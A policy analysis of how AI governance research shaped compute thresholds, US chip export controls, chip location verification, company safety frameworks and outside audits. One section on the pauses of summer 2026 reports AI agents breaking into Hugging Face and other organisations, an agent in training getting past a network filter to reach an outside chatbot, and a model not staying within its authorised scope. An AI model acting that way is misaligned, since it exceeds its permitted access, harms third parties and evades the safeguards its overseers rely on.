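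### How many models the thresholds cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, two of them with more than 10^26. To forecast the numbers for 2028, Kumar and Manning assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They estimated how much of it would go to training released models, then divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

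| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These counts cover models worldwide, so not all of them would be subject to EU or US law. Kumar and Manning also used a database that includes only notable models, so their medians are probably too low. But even 165 models would be almost five for each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit when enforcement began.

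Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

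### Hooker's critique

The best-known critic of these thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere. She was also a listed author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which stated that being listed did not mean agreeing with every claim. In a July 2024 paper, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She called thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on her paper, argues mainly that computation is only one source of a model's capabilities and that capabilities are only one source of risk.

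Heim and Koessler agree with much of this but think it misses what a threshold is for. They would use a threshold as an initial filter to decide which models officials and developers should examine. The safeguards each model needs would then depend on tests of that model. EU law already does something similar by requiring online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, though not all such platforms are harmful.

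This answers Hooker well when the duty above the threshold is to report or to test. It would be a poor answer if a law banned models above 10^26 FLOP, but none of the laws in the table does. The investor Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if a model of that size was needed to "cure cancer". Under SB 53, the developer could train and release the model if it published the required safety information.

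Hooker's argument is stronger on whether the filter catches dangerous models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, rivalled leading American models on many reasoning tests. It was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts that model's training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The Commission could still designate such a model, but California could not, regardless of its test results.

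### Better algorithms and computation after training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halves every eight months, in line with published estimates, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have taken about a tenth as much when SB 53 came into force 26 months later. *Frontier AI Regulation* anticipated this and suggested lowering the threshold automatically as new models did better on standard tests.

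Yet Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 already captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The two proposals conflict because their aims differ. A government that wants to cover every model with a given dangerous capability has to keep lowering the threshold, while one that wants early warning from the most advanced models has to keep raising it. The AI Act supports the second aim, since it defines these capabilities relative to the most advanced models. But a model that was the most advanced two years ago is no safer now unless society has learned to defend against it.

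Developers also improve models after the main training run. Heim and Koessler report that these improvements can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. A developer could therefore stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune the model, and stay under the American threshold with a system that performs as if it had been trained with several times the limit. Models can also use more computation on each answer, which training totals don't include, and a small model can learn from a large one's answers. New York's legislature tried to cover this last case. As first passed, the RAISE Act also applied to models derived from a larger covered model if the computation for the derived model cost more than $5 million.

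Expert advice on which computation to count has changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later computation was small and hard to measure. A year later Heim co-wrote the study for the Commission, which recommended counting all computation that directly adjusts the released model, unless there was a clear reason for an exception. Later computation is no longer always small, and it made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1. Erben and colleagues concede that any definition will give developers a reason to design around it.

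### A provisional number that stays in law

Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its threshold regularly, and the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold as technology changes. The order's threshold had not changed when the order was revoked, and the Act's had not changed when Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026. Changing a threshold is awkward because raising it looks like deregulation and lowering it brings in companies that had not expected to be covered. Keeping it stable also has some value because developers plan large training runs months ahead.

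American legislators have kept the 10^26 threshold mostly by copying it. In 2023, no known model had been trained with that much compute. If the largest training runs have since grown fourfold a year, a bill introduced in July 2026 would have needed a threshold of about 6 × 10^27 to be as far above them as 10^26 was in 2023. The FRONTIER Act used 10^26, so it would cover many more developers than the same threshold would have in 2023.

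Raising the EU threshold once would not help for long. At fourfold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold in about 20 months, so as many models would soon exceed a threshold of 10^26 as had exceeded 10^25. Erben and colleagues therefore also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year.

### Other ways to draw the line

Kumar and Manning tested a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer might not know in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on a rival's training run, which might be secret. Officials could solve this by publishing an updated fixed threshold every six months.

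Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. In 2025, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for rules triggered by how much a company spends on AI research and development. This suits developers that update their models constantly or use them internally before release, and it avoids disputes over when an updated model counts as a new one. But it can miss a small company with a dangerous model, especially if the test is revenue. On Clark's figures, a start-up with $1 billion from investors could pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP before it had sold anything. SB 53 handles this by combining the two approaches, so such a start-up would have the basic duties but would not have to publish a safety framework.

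The number of users is easy to verify but unknown until after release. Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they are expensive and need a finished model. JOLT Digest (2026) questions the use of operation counts but accepts that companies need a clear line and that a test with many vague criteria would discourage innovation. For now, training compute seems hard to replace as the first filter, but legislators should treat the specific threshold as temporary.

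### Applying the four tests

Compute thresholds pass the test of specificity, but the matching numbers are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because a round power of ten is not a very distinctive choice. Two groups picking at random from 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 would agree one time in three. The decision to base legal duties on the number of training operations at all is better evidence.

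There is good evidence of who brought the compute threshold from research into policy in Washington, since Alstott's testimony contained the number and RAND supplied drafts for the order. No one has documented who did so for the EU's 10^25 threshold. The European Commission (2025) does say that outside experts' work, including the study by Erben and colleagues, informed its 2025 guidelines. That work preceded the guidelines, but nine months after issuing them the Commission had still not adopted the work's main recommendation, a threshold of 10^26.

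*Frontier AI Regulation* was published first, but the figure in it may have come from discussions with officials, so publication dates cannot show who influenced whom.

Even without the research, legislators would have limited which developers to cover, because they wanted to reassure small companies. In 2024 Scott Wiener defended SB 1047's threshold as a clear way to exclude models that could not cause critical harm. The political usefulness of compute thresholds probably helped them survive the revocation of Biden's order. Without the research, legislators might well have used revenue or the number of users instead, as the EU does for online platforms. A new developer may have no revenue or users until it releases a model, so the duties to notify officials and protect the model during training would have started too late.

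## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls act earlier than compute thresholds, by limiting which companies can buy chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Both parties in Congress have supported these controls, partly because the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China, which opponents use against most AI rules, supports this one. Researchers also influenced the controls unusually directly, since several took jobs in the White House and helped write them.

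### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps lists of goods that companies need a licence to export. Most applicants get one. In fiscal 2023 the bureau took 38 days on average per application and refused 2% of 37,943 applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). For advanced chips going to China, the October 2022 rules set refusal as the default.

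The first definition of an advanced chip used a performance score, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600. Nvidia slowed the connections to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. Commerce dropped the connection test in October 2023, which ended those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only 2,368.

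The A800 was therefore legal for about a year. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* attributes such delays to the number of parties that must agree to each update, including several US agencies, the industry and allied governments. As a result, the US issues 200 pages of rules every year or so, while China finds the gaps much sooner.

*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the controls also cover the software and machines for making chips, and the components a Chinese company would need to build such machines itself. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) describes the provision on "U.S. persons", which restricts what American citizens and green card holders may do for advanced chipmakers in China.

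An ordinary export ban would miss much of this trade, because Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The US therefore uses the "foreign direct product rule", which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology. Trump's first administration applied this rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, after suppliers avoided a simpler ban by shipping from outside the United States. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to add their own controls, which are looser.

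### Influence by paper and influence by person

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives the fullest account of where the 2022 rules came from, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Gregory Allen, an export control specialist at CSIS, told its reporters that two institutions outside government had the most influence. One was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown research centre that Jason Matheny founded. The other was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress that recommended export controls in a 2021 report.

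Saif Khan of CSET had mapped the chip supply chain to find the points where China depended on other countries. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), he and Carrick Flynn argued that China could not run advanced chip factories without machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If the three countries refused to sell the machines, China would have to keep importing advanced chips. Democracies could then refuse chips to particular users, such as China's military or surveillance agencies, and still sell to everyone else.

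By 2021 Khan and Matheny had joined the Biden administration, along with Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra from CSET and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. According to The Wire China, they had been told since the presidential transition to prepare controls on chipmaking machines, much as Khan and Flynn had proposed. The plan later expanded to deny advanced AI chips to all of China.

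The extension was also what surprised the industry most, and it went well beyond what Khan and Flynn had recommended. The researchers' presence in government explains the difference better than their publications do. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the policy, and much of his work was getting the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate, which he couldn't have done by publishing a paper. But the publications may have helped the researchers get those jobs, so the two kinds of influence are hard to separate completely.

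The 2022 controls do better than Biden's executive order on the four tests of influence. The focus on machines from three countries is specific, and the people who carried it into government can be named. The dates are less clear-cut, because Khan and Flynn wrote two years before the rules, but Trump's first administration had already pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. McGuire himself credits that administration with showing that the US had the legal tools. CSET also found that the Chinese military relied on American chip technology, but it published this in mid-2022, after Biden had approved the controls, so the finding could only help to defend them.

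Some tightening would probably have come even without the researchers, because Republicans in Congress wanted stricter controls than Biden did. The timing was partly due to China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, which created what one former official called an "enabling environment". The rules followed within ten weeks. Without the researchers, later, narrower rules aimed at particular Chinese companies seem more likely than a ban on AI chip exports to the whole country.

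### The reversals of 2025

Influence that depended on people in government proved vulnerable when the administration changed. In 2025 Trump's officials closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped to design the controls. The export bureau lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences. A former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Another official told Malay Mail that the backlog of licence applications was the longest in more than three decades.

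The first policy to be reversed was the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's Commerce Department issued a week before he left office. The department worried that China was getting chips through third countries. The rule let about 18 close allies buy chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the ban on sales to China. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with 10^26 or more operations.

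Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that selling more American chips abroad means more will leak to China, while selling fewer leaves more room for Chinese suppliers. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought the rule sacrificed too many legitimate sales. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The government can change export rules without the usual public comment period, which helped Biden's officials act quickly and later helped Trump's undo their work.

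The administration then blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that the US was better off if China depended on American-designed chips. Khan and Flynn had also wanted China to depend on imported chips, but as a way to deny them to dangerous users, and only if China could not get the machines to make its own. Huang's argument largely dropped these conditions.

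Congress then considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill. The act's author, Senator Jim Banks, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores 15,832, more than three times the 2022 limit. The government was to get a quarter of the revenue from these sales. In January 2026, a new rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

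### What the licensing records contain

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, about a quarter. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

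Alibaba's share alone, 75,000 chips, could have performed 10^26 operations in about 39 days, assuming each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity.

Very few of the chips appear to have arrived, however. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the records mark the large orders as "not shipped". None had reached China by May, and in July the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The approvals were still a large policy reversal, but they probably had little effect on China's supply of chips.

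### The smuggling scandal and the defence bill

In late October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese asset with close personal ties to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer, and investigators already suspected it of getting restricted chips into China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

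Huang had previously said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 1 December he accepted in closed testimony that some had ended up in China, but insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a smuggler (The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

The administration had begun to tighten the rules by then. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which bars listed companies from buying American technology without a licence. A week earlier it had issued an interim rule on remote access. Export law traditionally applies to the physical chip, so a Chinese developer could rent a cluster in Malaysia without anyone exporting anything to China. The interim rule is a first step towards stopping such rentals of clusters large enough to train advanced models.

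In Congress, supporters of stricter controls had been trying to add three bills to the annual defence bill since at least July, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. The scandal therefore gave an existing plan more votes. Republican leaders also had a reason to settle the terms before the Democrats took control in January. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three:

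- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and limit remote access to advanced chips.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking machines and let the US impose its own limits abroad if they refused. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China to a licence requirement.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to a banned destination.

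Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so important details remained unclear. Eastland describes the Blackwell ban as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a draft that permanently bans the most advanced chips. Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China, so even a permanent ban might mostly prevent him from reversing that policy later. If the ban covers only chips more powerful than the H200, Commerce could resume licensing the H200.

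The defence bill has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in it because he wants more money for defence and the war in Iran. A statute would be much harder to reverse than the rules he relaxed in 2025.

### Location verification, from paper to bill

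The Chip Security Act is the best case for judging the influence of papers alone, because no group of researchers in this field joined the White House staff to draft it.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit asked how governments could check compliance with rules on large training runs. He proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, that developers keep records of how each snapshot was produced, and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. Random sampling keeps the number of inspections small. If a smuggler has removed 500 of 10,000 chips, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). Inspectors must first know who owns the chips, so Shavit also wanted governments to track sales.

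*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed a security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence. A few months later, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described a simpler method that uses the speed of light to check where a chip is.

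To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device cannot answer for it. A smuggler cannot make the reply arrive sooner, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is within the permitted area. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, because the network may be slow.

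Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The table compares the research with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

| Research proposal | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips record evidence of what they train (Shavit) | Checks only need to detect diversion |
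| Inspectors visit a random sample (Shavit) | "Periodic" audits are one permitted method |
| Governments know who holds each chip (Shavit) | Commerce may keep such records but need not |
| A module can stop an unlicensed chip (Aarne, Fist and Withers) | Commerce studies stronger mechanisms for up to two years, then may require them within two more |
| Timed replies establish location (Brass and Aarne) | One permitted method; exporters must use some method within a year |

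The bill shares the research's aim of checking location but leaves most of the technical details to Commerce. A company might comply through audits alone, without changing its chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that unless audits are random or come at very short notice, a company could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. The 2025 version required checks within 180 days, but the deadlines have since slipped. That version also obliged Commerce to require any stronger mechanisms it judged appropriate, whereas the committee text only permits Commerce to do so. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the changes, which is plausible but unproven.

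The dates are consistent with the research having influenced policy, but tracking a valuable product is too obvious an idea to be good evidence by itself. The use of timed replies is more distinctive. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who backed the House bill and argued that the technology already existed, probably helped bring the research into Congress. Reports of smuggling would probably have led to some kind of tracking bill without the papers. The research mattered more as an answer to the industry's objection that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, when it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to install software that can locate its processors.

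In 2025, Green-Lowe listed the monitoring of computing clusters among his orphaned policies because its technical details and costs were unsettled. The bill would require the Commerce Department to settle some of them, but only after it becomes law.

### Do the controls work?

If the controls are a mistake, the researchers who helped bring them about can't count them as a success. Huang's main argument against them is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. China also retaliated against the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals, and in 2025 the US lifted new controls on chip-design software to get some of those exports back. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules.

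ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* gives one reply to the Huawei argument. Chhabra dates China's drive for self-reliance to the first Trump administration's actions against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, years before the 2022 rules. He may be right about when the drive began, but losing access to Nvidia's best chips surely gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei.

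There is better evidence that China is short of chips. In June 2025 the Commerce Department expected China to produce only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, while the applications released in November 2026 covered 3.4 million. Sellers may have applied for more than their customers would have bought, but even a tenth of that number would exceed the production estimate. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of gaps in the early rules and good engineering than of whether chips matter.

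A shortage of chips delays Chinese developers but does not stop them. Suppose the controls leave them with a quarter of the computation they would otherwise have (an invented figure). If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, they would reach that capability about 16 months later, or sooner if their supply of chips is also growing. The delay could be valuable if American developers used it to make their models safer, but the Trump administration has mostly treated the American lead as a reason to hurry.

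Supporters disagree about what the delay is for. Biden's officials said that it would hold back China's military modernisation. Dean Ball, who helped to write Trump's AI action plan, told The Wire China that this was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition, since the Chinese military would get what it needed whether or not companies could buy the H20. He has a point, because an army can meet many of its needs with a few thousand smuggled chips, and no licensing system will catch every shipment of that size. Controls are better at limiting how many people and businesses a country can serve with AI, and how large a model its companies can train. Researchers who wanted to slow the largest training runs therefore have a stronger claim to success than those who wanted to deny AI to the Chinese military.

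## Company safety frameworks and outside audits under competition

A company can adopt a researcher's proposal without waiting for a legislature and drop it just as quickly. AI developers did both with safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Outside auditing, which the industry resisted for longer, became law in Illinois in July 2026 and, in a much weaker form, in California two months later.

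### From company policy to legal duty

In September 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR, described "responsible scaling policies". A developer with such a policy states in advance which capabilities it could not handle safely with its current precautions, and tests for early signs of them as its models improve. If a model gains one of those capabilities before better precautions are ready, the developer pauses. People who feared AI and people who did not yet see any danger could both accept this, because they only had to agree on what evidence should trigger a pause.

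Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to promise to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. Four more companies signed later, but in March 2025 METR counted only 12 with a published policy.

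The policies had some effect on what companies did. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a limit in its policy, so it released the model in May 2025 with tighter security and stronger filters against questions about biological weapons.

California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it then made the practice a legal duty, but left out the promise to pause. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would create "a level playing field" by codifying the companies' voluntary commitments. It also noted that developers in the EU give their safety plans to regulators privately. California's disclosures are less detailed but public.

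### A model of the race

A company that takes precautions may lose to one that doesn't. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its progress is c − s, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much it minds losing.

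Suppose company A has a capability of 0.8, company B has 0.5, and e is 0.5 for both. B can overtake A only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below A's. In the original model the teams choose at the same time, but the example is easier to follow if B chooses after seeing A's level.

| A's safety level | Value to B of letting A win | Value to B of overtaking | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
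| 1.0 | 0.50 | just under 0.70 | B | about 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | just under 0.60 | B | about 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | just under 0.40 | B | about 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | just under 0.30 | A | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | just under 0.20 | A | 50% |

B overtakes whenever s − 0.3 is greater than 0.5 × s, which happens when A's safety level is above 0.6. A therefore does best at exactly 0.6, where it still wins. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader in this example still wins is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, A could take every precaution and win, but with a lead of 0.1 it would have to lower its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

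The table also shows how a promise by one company can fail. If A binds itself to a safety level of 0.9, it loses the race and the chance of disaster is still about 40%. If it binds itself to 0.7, the chance rises to about 60%. A legal minimum for both companies works much better. If neither may go below 0.71, A can choose full safety and still win, because B can no longer undercut it by enough.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. The second finding suggests that laws requiring disclosure could encourage risk-taking, although rivals can already learn a good deal by using each other's released models.

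The model exaggerates the pressure in at least two ways. It has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and several can be profitable at once. Also, until the race ends, precautions in the model only hold a developer back. A real company whose AI system breaks into someone else's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers long before any catastrophe, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful.

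### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised instead to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

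The company's reasoning closely resembles the model's. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. The new condition also follows the model's logic, since a developer with a larger lead can put more into safety. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

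Chris Painter of METR, which first described such policies, told *TIME* he worried that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition intensified. Other companies now have less reason to believe a similar promise, which makes an agreement between them harder to reach.

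Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would have carried on. But it was also the most convenient argument for its business, and nobody outside the company can check how much each consideration influenced the decision. SB 53 could not have prevented the change, because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work within six months. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.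 Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that this time the company said it would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

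The incidents best explain the pauses. Each pause came soon after a failure or its discovery, and the companies mostly stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. Anthropic paused after it had withdrawn its general promise to do so, which suggests that the promise was not the reason. Responsible scaling policies were also meant to stop a developer before its models caused harm, but these pauses followed real break-ins.

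Research still influenced what the companies did with the time. OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. Without a threshold written in advance, managers would have had to set one during the crisis. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted.

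Commercial interest probably limited how long the pauses lasted, but it did not always favour speed. Few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been good for business as well as safety. When two leading companies pause in the same month, each also loses less ground to the other than it would by pausing alone.

Company staff argued for restraint in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is evidence that some of the pressure came from inside the industry, but the break-ins better explain the timing of the pauses. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for coordination on the pace of AI progress and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, ANI reported.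 The White House accord later that month also included outside audits, but it is voluntary, so a company could abandon the audits as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

### A market for regulators

More than six years earlier, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed a compulsory version of outside oversight in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The FRONTIER Act echoes their proposal for licensed private regulators. They argued that governments lack the money and expertise to keep up with AI, while private firms could attract both. The government would set only the outcomes, and competing regulators, either businesses or non-profits, would work out how to achieve them.

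Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Clark and Hadfield proposed making each regulator show that its approach achieves the outcomes set by the government, or lose its licence. Regulators would then compete on price and method but not on how safe their clients were. For example, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, suggests that a government could set a measurable target for consumers' access to credit, which every private regulator of banks would have to meet.

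Judging regulators by outcomes works best when the outcomes happen often enough to count. Suppose a careless regulator has five clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year (an invented figure). After five years the regulator would have a 78% chance of a clean record (0.99^25), so the government could not use that record to tell it from a good one. For catastrophic risks, officials would have to judge regulators by their methods, which requires some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

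How to pay regulators is another difficulty. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market in which the government sets the regulators' incentives and can require every AI company to use one. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would behave well under close scrutiny, so regulators would earn nothing and look less closely, and companies could then go back to taking risks. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

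### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) describes its requirement for a yearly independent audit as the first in the country. Legislators based the rest of the law largely on the California and New York laws, and estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2028 they must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor must have access to staff or contractors with technical expertise in AI safety and can see unredacted documents, but the developer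 may allow this only on its own premises and forbid note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Developers that fail to arrange an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. They must also send Illinois summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Illinois uses almost the same narrow definition of an incident as SB 53, so it might not have heard about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face either.

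The auditor mainly checks whether a company kept its own promises, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. An auditor could catch a developer that secretly ignored a promise to pause, but could not object if the developer had openly deleted that promise. The audit could still reveal a good deal, because the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to enforce the framework.

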